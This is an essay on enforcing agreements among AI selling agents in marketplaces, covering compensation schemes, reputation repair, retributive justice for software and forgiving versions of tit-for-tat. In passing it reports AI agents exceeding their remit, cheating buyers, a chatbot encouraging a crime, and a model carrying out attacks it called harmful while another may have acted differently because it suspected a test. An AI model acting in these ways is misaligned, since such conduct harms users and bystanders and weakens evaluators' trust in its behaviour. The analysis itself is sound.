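When signed records establish the loss, the claimant states the amount and puts down a deposit. Anyone can challenge the claim within a set period by putting down their own deposit. If nobody does, Recourse pays. Cases with weaker evidence go to an arbitrator, and the losing side pays the arbitrator's fee. If the two deposits are equal, a challenge is worthwhile only when the claim is more likely false than true. The system depends on somebody checking claims, and in a simulation with inflated claims and no challengers, losses were about five times as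 high as normal.

In another simulation, of a database, undoing mistakes without paying compensation left 5,000 units of harm, while Recourse left 2,470. Compensation accounted for only 1,198 units of that reduction, and the other 1,332 came from blocking some of the agent's actions. Conventional escrow with the same payment rules performed equally well.

The blockchain prevents a platform from keeping the money, but this protection can be expensive. At one illustrative level of network fees, Bindschaedler and colleagues put the cost of settling an undisputed claim at $278. For small jobs, escrow with a platform that both sides trust is a better choice.

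### Restoring an agent's standing

Blycha and colleagues also propose a way for agents to regain trust. After a verified breach, each agent that deals with the offender would reduce its standing in proportion to the breach, then restore it once the offender had made amends.

Blycha and colleagues take the idea from the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's account of the BaMbuti, hunters in the Ituri forest of central Africa. A man named Cephu secretly placed his net in front of everyone else's to catch the game first. The band took back the meat and spent hours mocking and ignoring him. That night he joined in the singing, and the others treated him as one of them again. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that critics have accused Turnbull of idealising the BaMbuti, and say they use the story only for the structure of the sanction.

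In the marketplace, buyers might insist on paying a seller only on delivery until it had compensated its victim. This restriction would end when the seller repaired the harm, so it would give the seller a reason to pay promptly that a fixed 30-day suspension would not. If buyers refused to deal with the seller at all until it paid 70, a seller that expected at least four more jobs, at a profit of 20 each, would do better to pay. But if a new account cost less than 70, resetting its identity would be cheaper still.

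Nobody knows whether such a system would change how agents behave. Blycha and colleagues speculate that language models may respond to disapproval because they learned from human writing, and they propose simulations to find out. They also want to measure how often agents would make false reports.

A buyer should check a seller's record before paying in advance, even after the seller has made amends. The buyer can skip this check only if the seller's bond will reliably cover the full 70, since the buyer then gains 20 whether or not the seller does the job.

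### Harm that compensation cannot reach

Some harm cannot be repaired. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 failures between people and AI agents, and finds that in 42 of them the affected users had no effective way to put things right. In one case, an agent testing what it could do in a booking system removed a stranger from a waiting list and could not restore the person's place. The stranger had no agreement with the agent or its user, so no contract could have provided for the repair.

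*Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes sorting an agent's possible actions into five classes in advance, based on what could later be restored or compensated. By default, the system asks for approval before any action in the three least reversible classes. These include actions whose harm money could cover, because the harm can still be serious before the money arrives. Recourse does not cover data leaks or irreversible transfers. If a seller publishes a buyer's confidential data, a court may put a price on the loss, but the data will not become secret again, so preventing such breaches matters more than planning compensation for them.

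Compensation also fails when many victims each lose very little. Suppose a seller secretly skips 1% of the work on each of 5,000 jobs, which makes each job worth 1% less. The buyers lose 3,500 in total, but each loses only 0.70, which is not worth claiming, so the seller keeps the 1,500 it saved. The marketplace could bring one claim on behalf of all the buyers if it can detect a fault that no single buyer had much reason to look for.

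Finally, the seller may not have enough money. Suppose it breaks ten agreements at once and owes each buyer 70, but has only a bond of 100. Sharing the bond equally gives each buyer 10. Paying claims in the order they arrive gives one buyer 70, another 30 and the other eight nothing. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests, a bond worth ten times the maximum payment covered up to eight simultaneous failures but not sixteen. Copies of one model are likely to fail together, so an owner that runs many of them needs a larger bond than one based on its average losses.

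Insurance could cover losses that the offending seller can't repay. If a marketplace charged every seller 1 per job and pooled the money, it could pay each injured buyer 70 as long as sellers broke no more than one agreement in 70. Buyers would recover everything they had lost, but most of the money would come from sellers that had kept their agreements, and a bankrupt cheat would contribute almost nothing.

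## Retribution: whether a software agent can deserve a penalty

If an insurance pool pays the cheated buyer 70, the buyer has lost nothing, but the seller still has the 30 it saved by cheating. Many people would feel that something was missing. Retributivists explain this feeling by saying the seller deserves to be worse off because of what it did. It is much less clear whether a program can deserve this than whether a person can.

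### Desert and two kinds of retributivism

Whether someone deserves something depends on what they have done, regardless of the good or harm that would follow. A student deserves a high mark for excellent work even if a low one would make her study harder. How much punishment someone deserves depends on how serious the wrong was.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014) tests the idea with a hypothetical rapist who can no longer offend because of illness. A judge could send him to relax on a tropical island and deter others by posting fake videos of him in prison. Many people would think he should get a harsher sentence even if nobody ever discovered the trick. Similarly, a marketplace could publicly fine a seller 70 and secretly return the money. Other sellers would be just as wary of cheating, but a retributivist would object if a seller is the kind of thing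 that can deserve a fine.

Positive retributivism holds that the guilty should be punished because they deserve it. Negative retributivism holds only that nobody may punish the innocent, or punish the guilty out of proportion to their wrong. Under the negative view, the reason to punish the guilty has to come from another justification, such as deterrence. Most positive retributivists accept the negative limits too.

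| View | Fining an innocent seller would deter others | Fining the guilty seller would prevent nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence alone | Reason to fine | No reason to fine |
| Negative retributivism | Must not fine | No reason to fine |
| Positive retributivism | Must not fine | Reason to fine |

Negative retributivism is useful even if no program can deserve anything, because it also protects people. It forbids a marketplace from fining a hundred owners for a breach by one owner's agent. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is hard to explain why the size of a penalty should depend on how bad the wrong was without some notion of desert.

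Desert and deterrence can also lead to different penalties. When a marketplace catches one cheat in ten, it needs a penalty above 300 to deter the seller of the computing job. A retributivist would reply that a low chance of being caught doesn't make the seller's wrong any worse. Under the rule of an eye for an eye, the penalty would be 70, the buyer's loss. But most retributivists also consider the offender's state of mind, so in their view a careless seller deserves less than one that planned to keep the money. Some think desert sets only a rough range, and that the penalty within it can be chosen for deterrence. If that range were 50 to 150, a penalty of 300 would still be too high.

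Mulligan (2018), in *Revenge against Robots*, distinguishes retribution, which concerns what the wrongdoer deserves, from revenge, which involves the victim's personal desire. If the buyer forgives the seller and waives its refund, nobody is seeking revenge or compensation, but what the seller deserves has not changed. A programmer can build an agent that retaliates against cheats, but the retaliation would not show that the cheats deserved it.

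### The argument that software deserves nothing

The main argument against applying retribution to software has three premises:

1. Only a morally responsible agent can deserve punishment.
2. Moral responsibility requires an agent to understand what it is doing, to control it, and perhaps to have conscious experience.
3. Present software lacks at least one of these.

If all three are true, no present software agent deserves punishment.

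The law reaches a similar result more directly. Krook (2026) explains in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that the law treats AI as software or property, so an AI agent is not a legal person and cannot have a guilty mind. Krook discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who entered the grounds of a royal residence in 2021 with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. Chail had told his chatbot companion about the plan, and it had replied, "That's very wise." A person who said that would probably have been guilty of encouraging the crime. The judge found that the chatbot's words had contributed to the crime, but only Chail was on trial.

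It is hard to deny that only responsible agents can deserve punishment. A storm that destroys a server may cost the owner more than any cheating agent does, but nobody thinks the storm deserves to be punished. Courts sometimes penalise people without proof of fault, but the usual defence of such rules is that they make people careful, not that those people deserve the penalty. Mulligan accepts that a robot may be like a rock, which neither deserves nor fails to deserve any treatment. In that case, the robot's moral status gives no reason either to penalise it or to refrain.

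Language models have weakened the claim that software can't understand what it is doing. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), Danaher doubted that robots could have the beliefs and intentions that blame requires, partly because the best AI systems, such as chess computers and facial recognition, worked so differently from human minds. Unlike a chess computer, a language model can explain what a promise is. Okamoto and colleagues' purchasing agents nearly always mentioned the rule when they broke it. Some philosophers answer that programs only manipulate symbols whose meaning comes from people, and there is no agreed test that could settle the matter.

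Control is harder to assess. Philosophers have never agreed on what free will is, so Mulligan considers a modest standard, under which an agent acts freely if it does what it intends and nothing external forces it to act. Autonomous robots might meet this standard, but so might a dog that bites a postman, and few people think the dog deserves to suffer for it.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza proposed a more demanding standard, responsiveness to reasons. Roughly, an agent is responsible for an action if the process that produced it can recognise reasons to act differently, including moral ones, and would act on at least some of them. The process must also be the agent's own. The agent need not have been able to act differently in exactly the same circumstances, so an agent whose behaviour is fully determined can still be responsible.

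People can test a selling agent against this standard by changing its reasons, for example by telling it that a hospital is waiting for the results of the job, and watching what it does. If it cheats as often as before, it is not responding to that reason, even if it can describe the reason well. The evidence from models is mixed. In UK AISI's tests, Claude Mythos 5 went ahead with attacks that it had said would be harmful, while Claude Opus 5.5 held back, perhaps partly because it suspected a test.

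The requirement that the process be the agent's own is harder to apply. An owner can make a seller dishonest in a minute by telling it to cut costs by any means. If somebody could rewrite a person's values that easily, most of us would blame whoever did it. The case is less clear when the dishonesty comes from training. The seller did not choose its training, but people do not choose their upbringing either, and a bad upbringing rarely excuses them completely. One possible difference is that adults can reflect on the values they grew up with and gradually change them, while a model with fixed weights cannot do this in any lasting way.

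### The comparison with corporations

Courts convict and fine corporations even though corporations feel nothing, which is the best evidence that an offender does not need conscious experience. In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch (2019) describe Ying Hu's argument that a robot's procedure for moral decisions works much like a corporation's internal decision structure, so if corporations can be moral agents, sophisticated robots can be too. To qualify, a robot would have to make significant moral decisions, be able to communicate them to people, and act without immediate supervision. Some language-model agents arguably meet these conditions already.

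But a corporation consists of people who understand its promises and may be ashamed of breaking them, whereas a selling agent might contain no such people. Punishing a corporation alone also tends to leave the public unsatisfied. Danaher cites the 2008 financial crisis, after which many people wanted to see individual bankers punished. Abbott and Sarch use the comparison more cautiously than Hu, arguing only that an AI could be legally culpable, which can differ from being morally to blame.

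### Blame without suffering

The philosopher Zac Cogley thinks future robots could deserve blame even if they could not feel pain. *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, in The Gradient, sets out his argument using the example of a military robot that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms and are waving white flags. In one version, the robot kills them deliberately because other enemy soldiers had recently faked a surrender.

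Cogley argues that a robot would have to respond to moral criticism to be useful among people. Human behaviour is too varied for fixed rules, so the robot must learn from its mistakes, and people learn about their own mistakes partly by being blamed for them. The robot would therefore need what Cogley calls "machine guilt", an internal state that need not be felt but that represents an action as wrong, registers how serious it was, and causes the robot to revise its later judgments.

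On Cogley's account, blame identifies an action as wrong and invites the wrongdoer to acknowledge it. A robot with machine guilt can do wrong and acknowledge it, so blaming it makes sense and it deserves the blame. People could then destroy or disable it in a way that expresses condemnation. Cogley calls this "punishment*" because it may not be real punishment if the robot cannot be harmed.

Present language-model agents fit this description only partly, because a complaint does not change their weights.

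The larger problem is that Cogley's reasons for carrying out punishment* are mostly future benefits, such as deterring others and teaching the robot. A positive retributivist needs a reason that would remain without those benefits. Cogley suggests that engineers might design robots to correct themselves as soon as somebody tells them they have done wrong, so that nobody needs to punish* them. A positive retributivist would say that a reformed wrongdoer still deserves punishment. At most, Cogley's argument shows that software could deserve condemnation. Some retributivists similarly think that people who do wrong deserve censure but that any further hardship needs a separate justification.

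### The retribution gap

Danaher's main concern is a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone but nobody deserves it. People who suffer harm tend to look for a culprit. As robots do more, they will cause more harm, and people will want to blame the robots or their makers. But the robots may lack the mental capacities that blame requires, and the makers may have neither intended the harm nor been reckless or grossly negligent.

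Suppose an owner told its selling agent to be honest, the developer tested the model thoroughly, and the agent cheated anyway. Strict liability or insurance can still compensate the buyer, but neither makes anyone deserve punishment. Even if the makers deserve some blame, each person's share may seem tiny compared with the harm, because large teams build these systems.

Many breaches leave no such gap. An owner that told its selling agent to cheat, or kept using it after a hundred complaints, is an ordinary wrongdoer, even though it acted through software.

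A strict retributivist might deny that there is ever a gap, because if nobody deserves punishment, nobody is escaping what they deserve. Danaher accepts this but points out that the frustrated wish to punish can still do damage, because people may choose scapegoats or lose trust in the law. But opponents of retribution might find the public readier to listen to them.

One way to fill the gap is to announce in advance that senior managers answer for whatever their robots do, as military commanders answer for their troops. Such a rule ensures that someone is punished, but not that the person deserves it. As a warning, Danaher cites Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general whom the United States executed for his troops' war crimes in the Philippines. Communications had broken down, and he was allegedly unaware of the crimes.

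### Whether people want to punish machines

The punishments people choose for others suggest that many are retributivists. Danaher cites research by Kevin Carlsmith and John Darley, who found that people match punishments to how serious the wrong was and how much the offender was to blame, sometimes even when they say they favour deterrence.

There is less evidence about machines. Cogley describes a 2012 experiment in which participants had to find seven items while a robot called Robovie kept score. However many they found, Robovie insisted that they had found only five. An experimenter was secretly controlling the robot, but 71% of participants thought it was acting entirely on its own. Afterwards, 65% held Robovie at least partly accountable. None would have held a vending machine accountable, and most would have held a person fully accountable. These answers don't show whether participants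 wanted to punish Robovie.

*Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) reviews the few studies that looked at punishment more directly. In surveys by Lima and colleagues, participants held AI systems moderately responsible for harm and said they wanted to punish them, but doubted that punishment would achieve retribution or deterrence. They thought it could only help to reform the system. They were also largely unwilling to give AI the assets or independence that the researchers considered necessary for punishing it.

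In Ferdig and Mishra's study, a computer program offered people an unfair share of some money. Participants gave up part of their own reward so that the program would get less, though they later recognised that money means nothing to a computer. People's first reactions to a cheating machine may therefore be more vengeful than their considered views.

Blame also depends on things that should be irrelevant. Danaher cites experiments in which people blamed a robot less if it explained what it was doing, or held it less responsible if it looked less human. All this research predates current language-model agents, which can explain themselves fluently but usually have no body. More importantly, surveys can show how large a retribution gap might be, but not whether any machine deserves punishment.

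### Resisting the wish to punish, or giving it an outlet

In *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, Kraaijeveld (2019) argues that people should resist the wish to punish when nobody deserves it. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. People in a city near Phoenix later threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres, but the vans belonged to Waymo, a different company with no connection to her death. Kraaijeveld admits that nobody can be sure what motivated the attackers, but sees the case as a likely example of scapegoating.

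The argument draws on work by the philosopher Isaac Wiegman. Anger at wrongdoers probably evolved because punishing them had useful effects, such as deterring them. Yet anger makes punishment seem right whatever its effects. People would feel this way whether or not punishment had any value of its own, so the feeling is not evidence of such value. Kraaijeveld suggests training oneself to think that retribution is not the right response when a robot causes harm and nobody is to blame.

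Kraaijeveld recognises that this argument does not refute retributivism, which might have other support. The argument also applies to humans. If it works, it equally undermines the feeling that a murderer deserves to suffer, and people who are very confident of that feeling may reject the argument.

Mulligan would rather satisfy the wish to punish, arguing that society should punish robots if doing so helps their victims recover, whatever the robots deserve. Mulligan imagines a gardening robot that learns to break windows instead of pruning bushes, for reasons its makers cannot explain. Anger at the robot is not mistaken in this case, because the robot caused the damage. One study found that revenge satisfies people when the offender suffers and also recognises why. Since a robot may be unable to show this recognition convincingly, Mulligan wants an authority or members of the public to recognise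 the punishment formally.

The benefit to victims is uncertain. Mulligan also cites research in which people who punished someone felt bad for longer because they kept thinking about the offender. Destroying a robot hurts its owner, who may be innocent. Danaher warns that companies might design robots to attract blame that the companies deserve. In a marketplace, the cheated buyer may be a program with no need for satisfaction. Its owner might want satisfaction, but a published ruling that the seller broke its promise could provide it without destroying anything.

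### Criminal punishment or civil remedies

The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy believes that existing criminal law could apply to AI with little change. As Abbott and Sarch explain, Hallevy argues that an offence has external elements, such as an act, and internal ones, such as intention, and that any entity that meets all of them can be guilty, whether it is a person, a corporation or an AI. Hallevy would also adapt existing sentences. According to Ungless and colleagues, deletion would replace the death penalty, and an AI sentenced to community service would work for the public good.

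A court could define "intention" so that a program can have it, as the law already does for companies. The court could then convict an AI without deciding whether it is morally responsible, so the conviction would not show that the AI deserved its sentence. The public also might not regard deletion as a punishment.

Abbott and Sarch begin with Random Darknet Shopper, an art project in which a program received $100 in bitcoin each week to spend in an online marketplace. It bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. Swiss police seized the program and its purchases, then returned everything except the drugs. A prosecutor could have charged someone in that case. Abbott and Sarch are more interested in "Hard AI Crimes", where no identifiable person has acted with a guilty mind.

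They conclude that punishing AI for such crimes would be coherent and could provide general deterrence and express condemnation, among other benefits. But it would require radical legal changes, and could harm innocent people or lead to unwanted rights for AI. They prefer modest changes to the criminal laws that apply to people, perhaps with wider civil liability. Krook also finds it impractical to hold AI agents responsible and would target their users and developers, as well as any people the agents hire.

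Civil remedies are an even better fit for broken agreements, because breaking a contract is not usually a crime. A human seller who took the 50 without intending to do the job could be guilty of fraud. If the seller is software, a prosecutor would have to find a person who had fraudulent intent, or persuade the court that a program can have it.

### The dilemma about suffering

Even if a software agent could deserve punishment, it might be impossible to punish, because punishment has to burden the offender. If an agent selling in a marketplace cannot suffer, taking its bond does not seem to burden it. If it can suffer, the marketplace needs a strong reason to make it suffer, especially when a refund and retraining would solve the practical problem.

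The philosopher Robert Sparrow raised a version of this dilemma for military robots in 2007. As Cogley explains, Sparrow held that frustrating a machine's desires does not by itself count as punishment. The machine must be able to suffer in a way that would make us feel we had seriously wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. But people would then have to worry about the safety of their robots as well as their soldiers, which defeats the purpose of sending robots to war. Owners of selling agents would face a similar problem, because running a hundred copies would be much less attractive if they had to treat each one as carefully as an employee.

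One reply is that a burden does not have to hurt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy prefers to define punishment as something intended to be burdensome, because some theorists deny that it must aim at pain. A fine still punishes a billionaire who barely notices it. So frustrating an agent's goals may be enough to punish it. Losing 70 sets back a seller that aims to finish the month with as much money as possible, whether or not it feels anything. Such a setback is enough for deterrence, which depends only on what the agent does.

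Retribution seems to require more than a setback to the agent's goal. A chess program that loses its queen is further from its goal, but few people think the loss is bad for the program. "Goal" here may only describe what the program tends to bring about. The billionaire, by contrast, has lost something that could have mattered to him. A fine would punish a seller in the retributivist's sense only if it were bad for the seller, which requires the seller to have interests of its own.

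Some philosophers think a being could have interests without feelings. On their view, being well off means getting what you want, so if you want loyal friends, you are worse off when they betray you, even if you never find out. If a seller really wants money, a fine could harm it without making it suffer. The marketplace would then need a good reason to cause that harm, so a milder form of the dilemma remains.

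This need not trouble a committed retributivist, who believes that desert justifies the harm punishment does to people too. The dilemma is more serious for anyone unsure whether software can deserve anything, because they might be harming an agent that cannot deserve it.

An agent's goals are also easy to change. An owner could instruct its selling agent to ignore fines, or to collect as many as possible, and a fine would then not frustrate the agent's goals. The fine would still cost the owner money, and an owner that ordered the breach may well deserve to lose it.

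## Retribution as a design rule: the arguments for and against

Designers can build a system that treats breaches as a retributivist would, even if no program deserves anything. A seller that breaks its agreement receives a penalty proportionate to the wrong, regardless of whether the penalty will do any good. A marketplace can adopt this rule for purely practical reasons, just as a football league can send players off for fouls without taking a view on free will.

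### Retaliating agents and fixed penalties

Designers could build retribution into the agents or into the marketplace. A retaliating agent responds to a breach directly, for example by cheating the seller in their next deal. A marketplace with fixed penalties publishes an amount for each kind of breach, such as 70 for an undelivered job, and collects it each time a breach is proven.

A retaliating buyer judges its own case and may be wrong about what happened. It also may not know how others are punishing the same seller. Nardin and colleagues describe an energy provider that interrupts its supply through human error. Customers may sue their broker, warn other people about it and switch to a competitor. The broker may sue the provider, and a regulator may fine the provider between 1% and 5% of its monthly profit. Each response might be proportionate on its own, but nobody checks the total.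 A marketplace that handles every penalty can take account of those a seller has already received.

The designer also has to decide what the penalty should be proportional to. The philosopher Michael Davis argued in the 1980s that a punishment should match the unfair advantage the wrongdoer took, not the harm. For the computing job, the penalty would then be 30 instead of 70. But a cheat that always paid 30 would end up with 20, the same as an honest seller, so it would have no reason to be honest. Harm is a more useful measure for a marketplace.

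### Threats that cost too much to carry out

Suppose a buyer and a seller deal for the last time, and the seller keeps the buyer's payment of 50 without doing the job. For a fee of 10, the buyer can have the marketplace investigate and fine the seller 70, but the marketplace keeps the fine. A buyer that cares only about its future balance won't pay the fee, because that would increase its loss from 50 to 60. A seller that foresees this can cheat without risking the fine.

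A buyer that always pays the fee, whatever the cost, is better off if the seller knows this. The seller would lose 20 by cheating and earn 20 by doing the job, so it does the job, and the buyer gains 20 without paying the fee.

The economist Thomas Schelling analysed threats of this kind in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). When carrying out a threat would hurt the person who makes it, others will believe it only if that person seems committed to it. The economist Robert Frank argued in 1988 that emotions provide this commitment. Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* retells his example of a farmer whose neighbour lets cattle stray into his wheat. A lawsuit would cost more than the damage, so the farmer would not sue if he were calculating, but he might if he were angry. Collins (2012) explains in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* that anger makes people punish a cheat even when doing so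 hurts them.

Friedman and Singh's *Equilibrium Vengeance* (2006) expresses the argument as a game. The first player can trust the second or refuse to deal. If it refuses, both get 0. If it trusts the second player and the second player cooperates, each gets 1. If the second player cheats, it gets 2 and the first player loses 1. A selfish second player would cheat, so the first player refuses to deal, and both get 0 when they could have had 1 each.

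Friedman and Singh then let the first player harm a cheat by giving up c of its own payoff for each unit of harm. A player's vengefulness, v, is the total it will give up, so the cheat loses v/c. Cheating now yields 2 − v/c. If v is greater than c, this is less than the 1 the second player gets by cooperating. For example, if c is 0.2, a player willing to give up 0.3 can take 1.5 from a cheat and leave it with 0.5. The second player then does better to cooperate, and the first can safely trust it.

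This works only if the second player can tell that the first is vengeful. If nobody can tell, vengeful players reduce their own payoffs by punishing cheats but get no better treatment than anyone else. Mistakes reduce those payoffs further, because vengeful players also punish accidental breaches. Friedman and Singh's long-run analysis has two possible outcomes: either nobody is vengeful and nobody gains from trade, or vengeful and non-vengeful players coexist and both gain.

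People have to guess at one another's characters. According to Living Economics, which summarises a paper by Frank, a society has more cheats when character is harder to detect. A buyer that is a simple program has an advantage here, because it could publish its code and let the marketplace confirm that it is running that code. A language-model buyer could publish its instructions, but these don't guarantee what it will do. Its owner could also shut it down after the breach to avoid paying the fee.

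The argument also assumes that the victim gains nothing by punishing. If the marketplace gave the 70 to the buyer, even a selfish buyer would pay 10 to get it, and its threat to punish would be credible without any desire for revenge. A marketplace that expects to stay open has a forward-looking reason to penalise today's breach, because doing so can deter other sellers who are watching. A retributive disposition is therefore most useful when a claim costs more than it recovers and no lasting authority will bring it.

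### Proportionality as a cap

When a marketplace catches only one cheat in ten, deterrence requires a penalty above 300, but a proportionate rule caps the penalty at the buyer's loss of 70. The cap reduces what honest sellers lose when the marketplace penalises them by mistake. If the marketplace wrongly penalises one honest seller in a hundred, the penalty needed for deterrence rises to more than 333. A penalty of 340 would then cost honest sellers an average of 3.40 a job, while a penalty of 70 would cost them 0.70.

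A penalty capped at 70 deters the seller only if the marketplace catches more than three breaches in seven, or about 43%. If it catches one in ten, the seller saves 30 by cheating and pays an average penalty of only 7. A marketplace that accepts the cap therefore has to check more jobs or rely on escrow. This is a drawback, but the cap also stops the marketplace from using enormous fines to make up for careless checking.

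Proportionate penalties also preserve marginal deterrence, because a seller that is already late owes less if it finishes the job than if it gives up. Unlike Ethereum's penalty, which grows when more offences are committed at the same time, a proportionate fine does not increase because unrelated agents failed that week.

Not everyone accepts the cap. *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) proposes a public agreement that the punishment for breaking agreements on developing AI will be more than proportionate to the advantage gained.

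A designer could also cap penalties without a retributive rule, because wrongful fines drive away honest sellers. That cap would rise whenever the expected benefits of a higher fine outweighed the costs, while a retributive cap would stay at 70.

### Penalties that need no forecast

To set a deterrent fine, a marketplace needs to know how often it catches cheats. If it thinks it catches one in five, it might charge 160, expecting cheats to pay an average of 32. If it really catches one in ten, they pay an average of 16 and still come out ahead. To use incapacitation, the marketplace must predict whether the seller will cheat again, and to use rehabilitation, it must predict whether retraining will work. Developers keep replacing their models, so a prediction based on last year's sellers may be wrong.

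A proportionate penalty depends only on what happened and how much harm it did. These facts can be hard to establish, since the marketplace can't see how much the job was worth to the buyer. If the rule considers intention, the marketplace also has to find out whether the seller meant to cheat. A published list of fixed penalties avoids both problems, but it treats some unequal breaches alike.

Fixed penalties are predictable too. A seller can look up the penalty for a breach before it accepts an order, and two sellers that commit the same breach receive the same penalty, even if one seems more likely to repeat it. But a marketplace could just as easily publish a list of deterrent fines, so predictability isn't unique to retribution.

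A proportionate rule may also seem fairer to the people who own the agents. In a 2006 study, Kevin Carlsmith let participants choose what they learned about a crime before sentencing the offender. They mostly asked first about matters relevant to retribution, such as how serious the harm was, rather than how likely the offender was to reoffend. Owners with similar instincts might more readily accept a fine of 70 for a loss of 70 than a fine of 300.

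People's instincts about punishment are a poor guide to what works. In one experiment in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, 399 people chose the conditions under which someone else would decide how much money to share with them. The most popular choice, at 42.5%, was to have a third person who earned money by imposing fines. But the paper's other experiments had shown that paying the third person to impose fines could reduce sharing.

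### How one mistake starts a feud

Tit-for-tat is the best-known retaliating strategy for the prisoner's dilemma. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. It won two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, but it works badly between players that make mistakes.

Suppose the payoffs are again 3 each for two cooperators, 1 each for two cheats, and 5 and 0 when one player cheats the other. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate until the first cheats by accident in round 2:

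| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First player | cooperates | cheats by mistake | cooperates | cheats | cooperates |
| Second player | cooperates | cooperates | cheats | cooperates | cheats |

Each player is now punishing the other for the previous punishment. They take turns getting 5 and 0, so each averages 2.5 a round, until another mistake either restores cooperation or makes both cheat every round.

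In the long run they do even worse. A player's move copies its partner's last move, which copied the player's own move before that, and so on back to the start. Each copy has a small chance of going wrong. After enough rounds, the number of errors in this chain is as likely to be odd as even, so the player is equally likely to cooperate or cheat. The two players' moves in any one round come from separate chains, so all four combinations are equally common. The average is therefore

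(3 + 0 + 5 + 1) / 4 = 2.25.

*Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) gives the same formula. Two players that chose their moves by tossing coins would earn just as much. Making mistakes rarer only delays the decline. If each move goes wrong 1% of the time, each player still cooperates about 91% of the time after ten rounds, but only 57% of the time after a hundred.

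The result is even worse when agents take turns, as trading partners often do. According to *Optimality Under Noise* (Neill, 2001), a single accidental defection then makes two tit-for-tat players punish each other continuously, and each gets a payoff of 1 until another mistake ends the cycle.

Retaliating against a partner's slip is not in a tit-for-tat player's own interest. If it forgave the slip, it would go back to earning 3 a round, but retaliating starts a feud in which it averages 2.5. This is why *Payoff Control in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018) says that tit-for-tat is not a subgame perfect equilibrium strategy, meaning that in some situations a player would do better to abandon it. Tit-for-tat therefore has the same credibility problem as the buyer that threatens to pay for an investigation.

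### Forgiveness and contrition

One repair is to forgive some breaches at random. The generous version of tit-for-tat that Boerlijst and colleagues describe always answers cooperation with cooperation but retaliates against only two thirds of defections. After a slip, two acts of retaliation follow on average before one player forgives.

With these payoffs, a player can safely forgive at most one third of its partner's breaches. A partner that cheats once gets 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. If it then cooperates, it has a two-thirds chance of losing 3 in the next round, an average loss of 2. If the player forgave more often, an occasional breach would be profitable.

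Contrite tit-for-tat gives each player a good or bad standing. A player that cheats without justification loses its good standing, and its partner may then cheat once in return without losing good standing. The offender cooperates in that round, which restores its good standing, and both players go back to cooperating. Over the two rounds, the offender receives payoffs of 5 and then 0, and its partner receives 0 and then 5, so neither comes out ahead.

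Yi, Baek and Choi (2016), in *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat*, wanted a repair that depends on neither standing nor randomness, which they note is unpopular in public policy. They checked all 65,536 strategies that follow fixed rules based on the last two rounds. Only four met their three requirements: restoring cooperation after a mistake, avoiding repeated exploitation and taking advantage of partners that always cooperate.

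A player using the chosen strategy normally plays tit-for-tat. When it notices its own mistake, it does the opposite of its partner's last move until both are cooperating again. If the partner cheats twice in a row while the player cooperates, the player goes back to tit-for-tat. Two players using this strategy recover from a mistake in three rounds.

| Strategy | After one slip | Average per round if 1% of moves go wrong |
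|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | A feud that only another mistake can end | 2.25 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | Two acts of retaliation on average | about 2.97 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | One act of retaliation, which the offender accepts | about 2.98 |
| Yi and colleagues' strategy | Both cheat once, then the offender accepts one act of retaliation | about 2.94 |

The table covers only accidental actions, and each repair has its own weakness. Contrite tit-for-tat fails if a player wrongly believes that its partner cheated. The player retaliates, the partner sees an unjustified breach, and they fall into a feud that yields 2.5 a round. The strategy that Yi and colleagues chose keeps cheating an unconditional cooperator after doing so once by accident, because the partner never retaliates. This stops unconditional cooperators, who are easy to exploit, from taking over a population, but a marketplace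 operator would not want sellers to behave this way.

The best repair also depends on the other agents. Wu and Axelrod (1995) found that generosity works very well when the other players have not adapted to mistakes, and that contrition works better when they have. Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that when players take turns, the cooperative outcome is a mix of strategies dominated by a forgiving one. Agents that deal with many partners at once may need to forgive even more. Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues (2018) show in *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity* that more forgiveness is necessary when one game affects behaviour in another.

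All of these repairs keep retaliation but stop it from provoking further retaliation. Contrite tit-for-tat comes closest to a retributive rule, since it treats a justified penalty differently from a new wrong. This works only if both agents agree about who wronged whom. A marketplace can provide this agreement by keeping one record of proven breaches, charging 70 once for each and then treating the matter as closed. It will still penalise some honest sellers by mistake, but those mistakes won't set off a cycle of retaliation.

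### What punishing costs

Retaliation can leave the punisher worse off. *Winners don't punish*, a 2008 paper by Anna Dreber and colleagues, describes an experiment in which pairs of people repeatedly chose whether to cooperate, defect or pay to make the other person lose money. The option to punish increased cooperation but not average earnings, and the people who earned the most punished the least.

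*When Punishment Pays* attributes this result to the experiment's design. With only two players, one can penalise the other for cheating by refusing to cooperate. In a larger group, refusing to cooperate also hurts players who did nothing wrong, so a penalty aimed at one person is more useful. Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, also studied pairs, and made some players stronger punishers than others. Players who had defected were most likely to start cooperating if their partner cooperated. Adding punishment brought no further benefit and sometimes provoked retaliation.

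Punishment may reduce a group's earnings only temporarily. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* reports that groups in which people could pay to punish one another earned less than other groups at first, but their earnings then rose steadily. The review *Optimizing the social utility of judicial punishment* also cites studies in which punishment raised average profits over many rounds, so a short experiment can make punishment look worse than it is.

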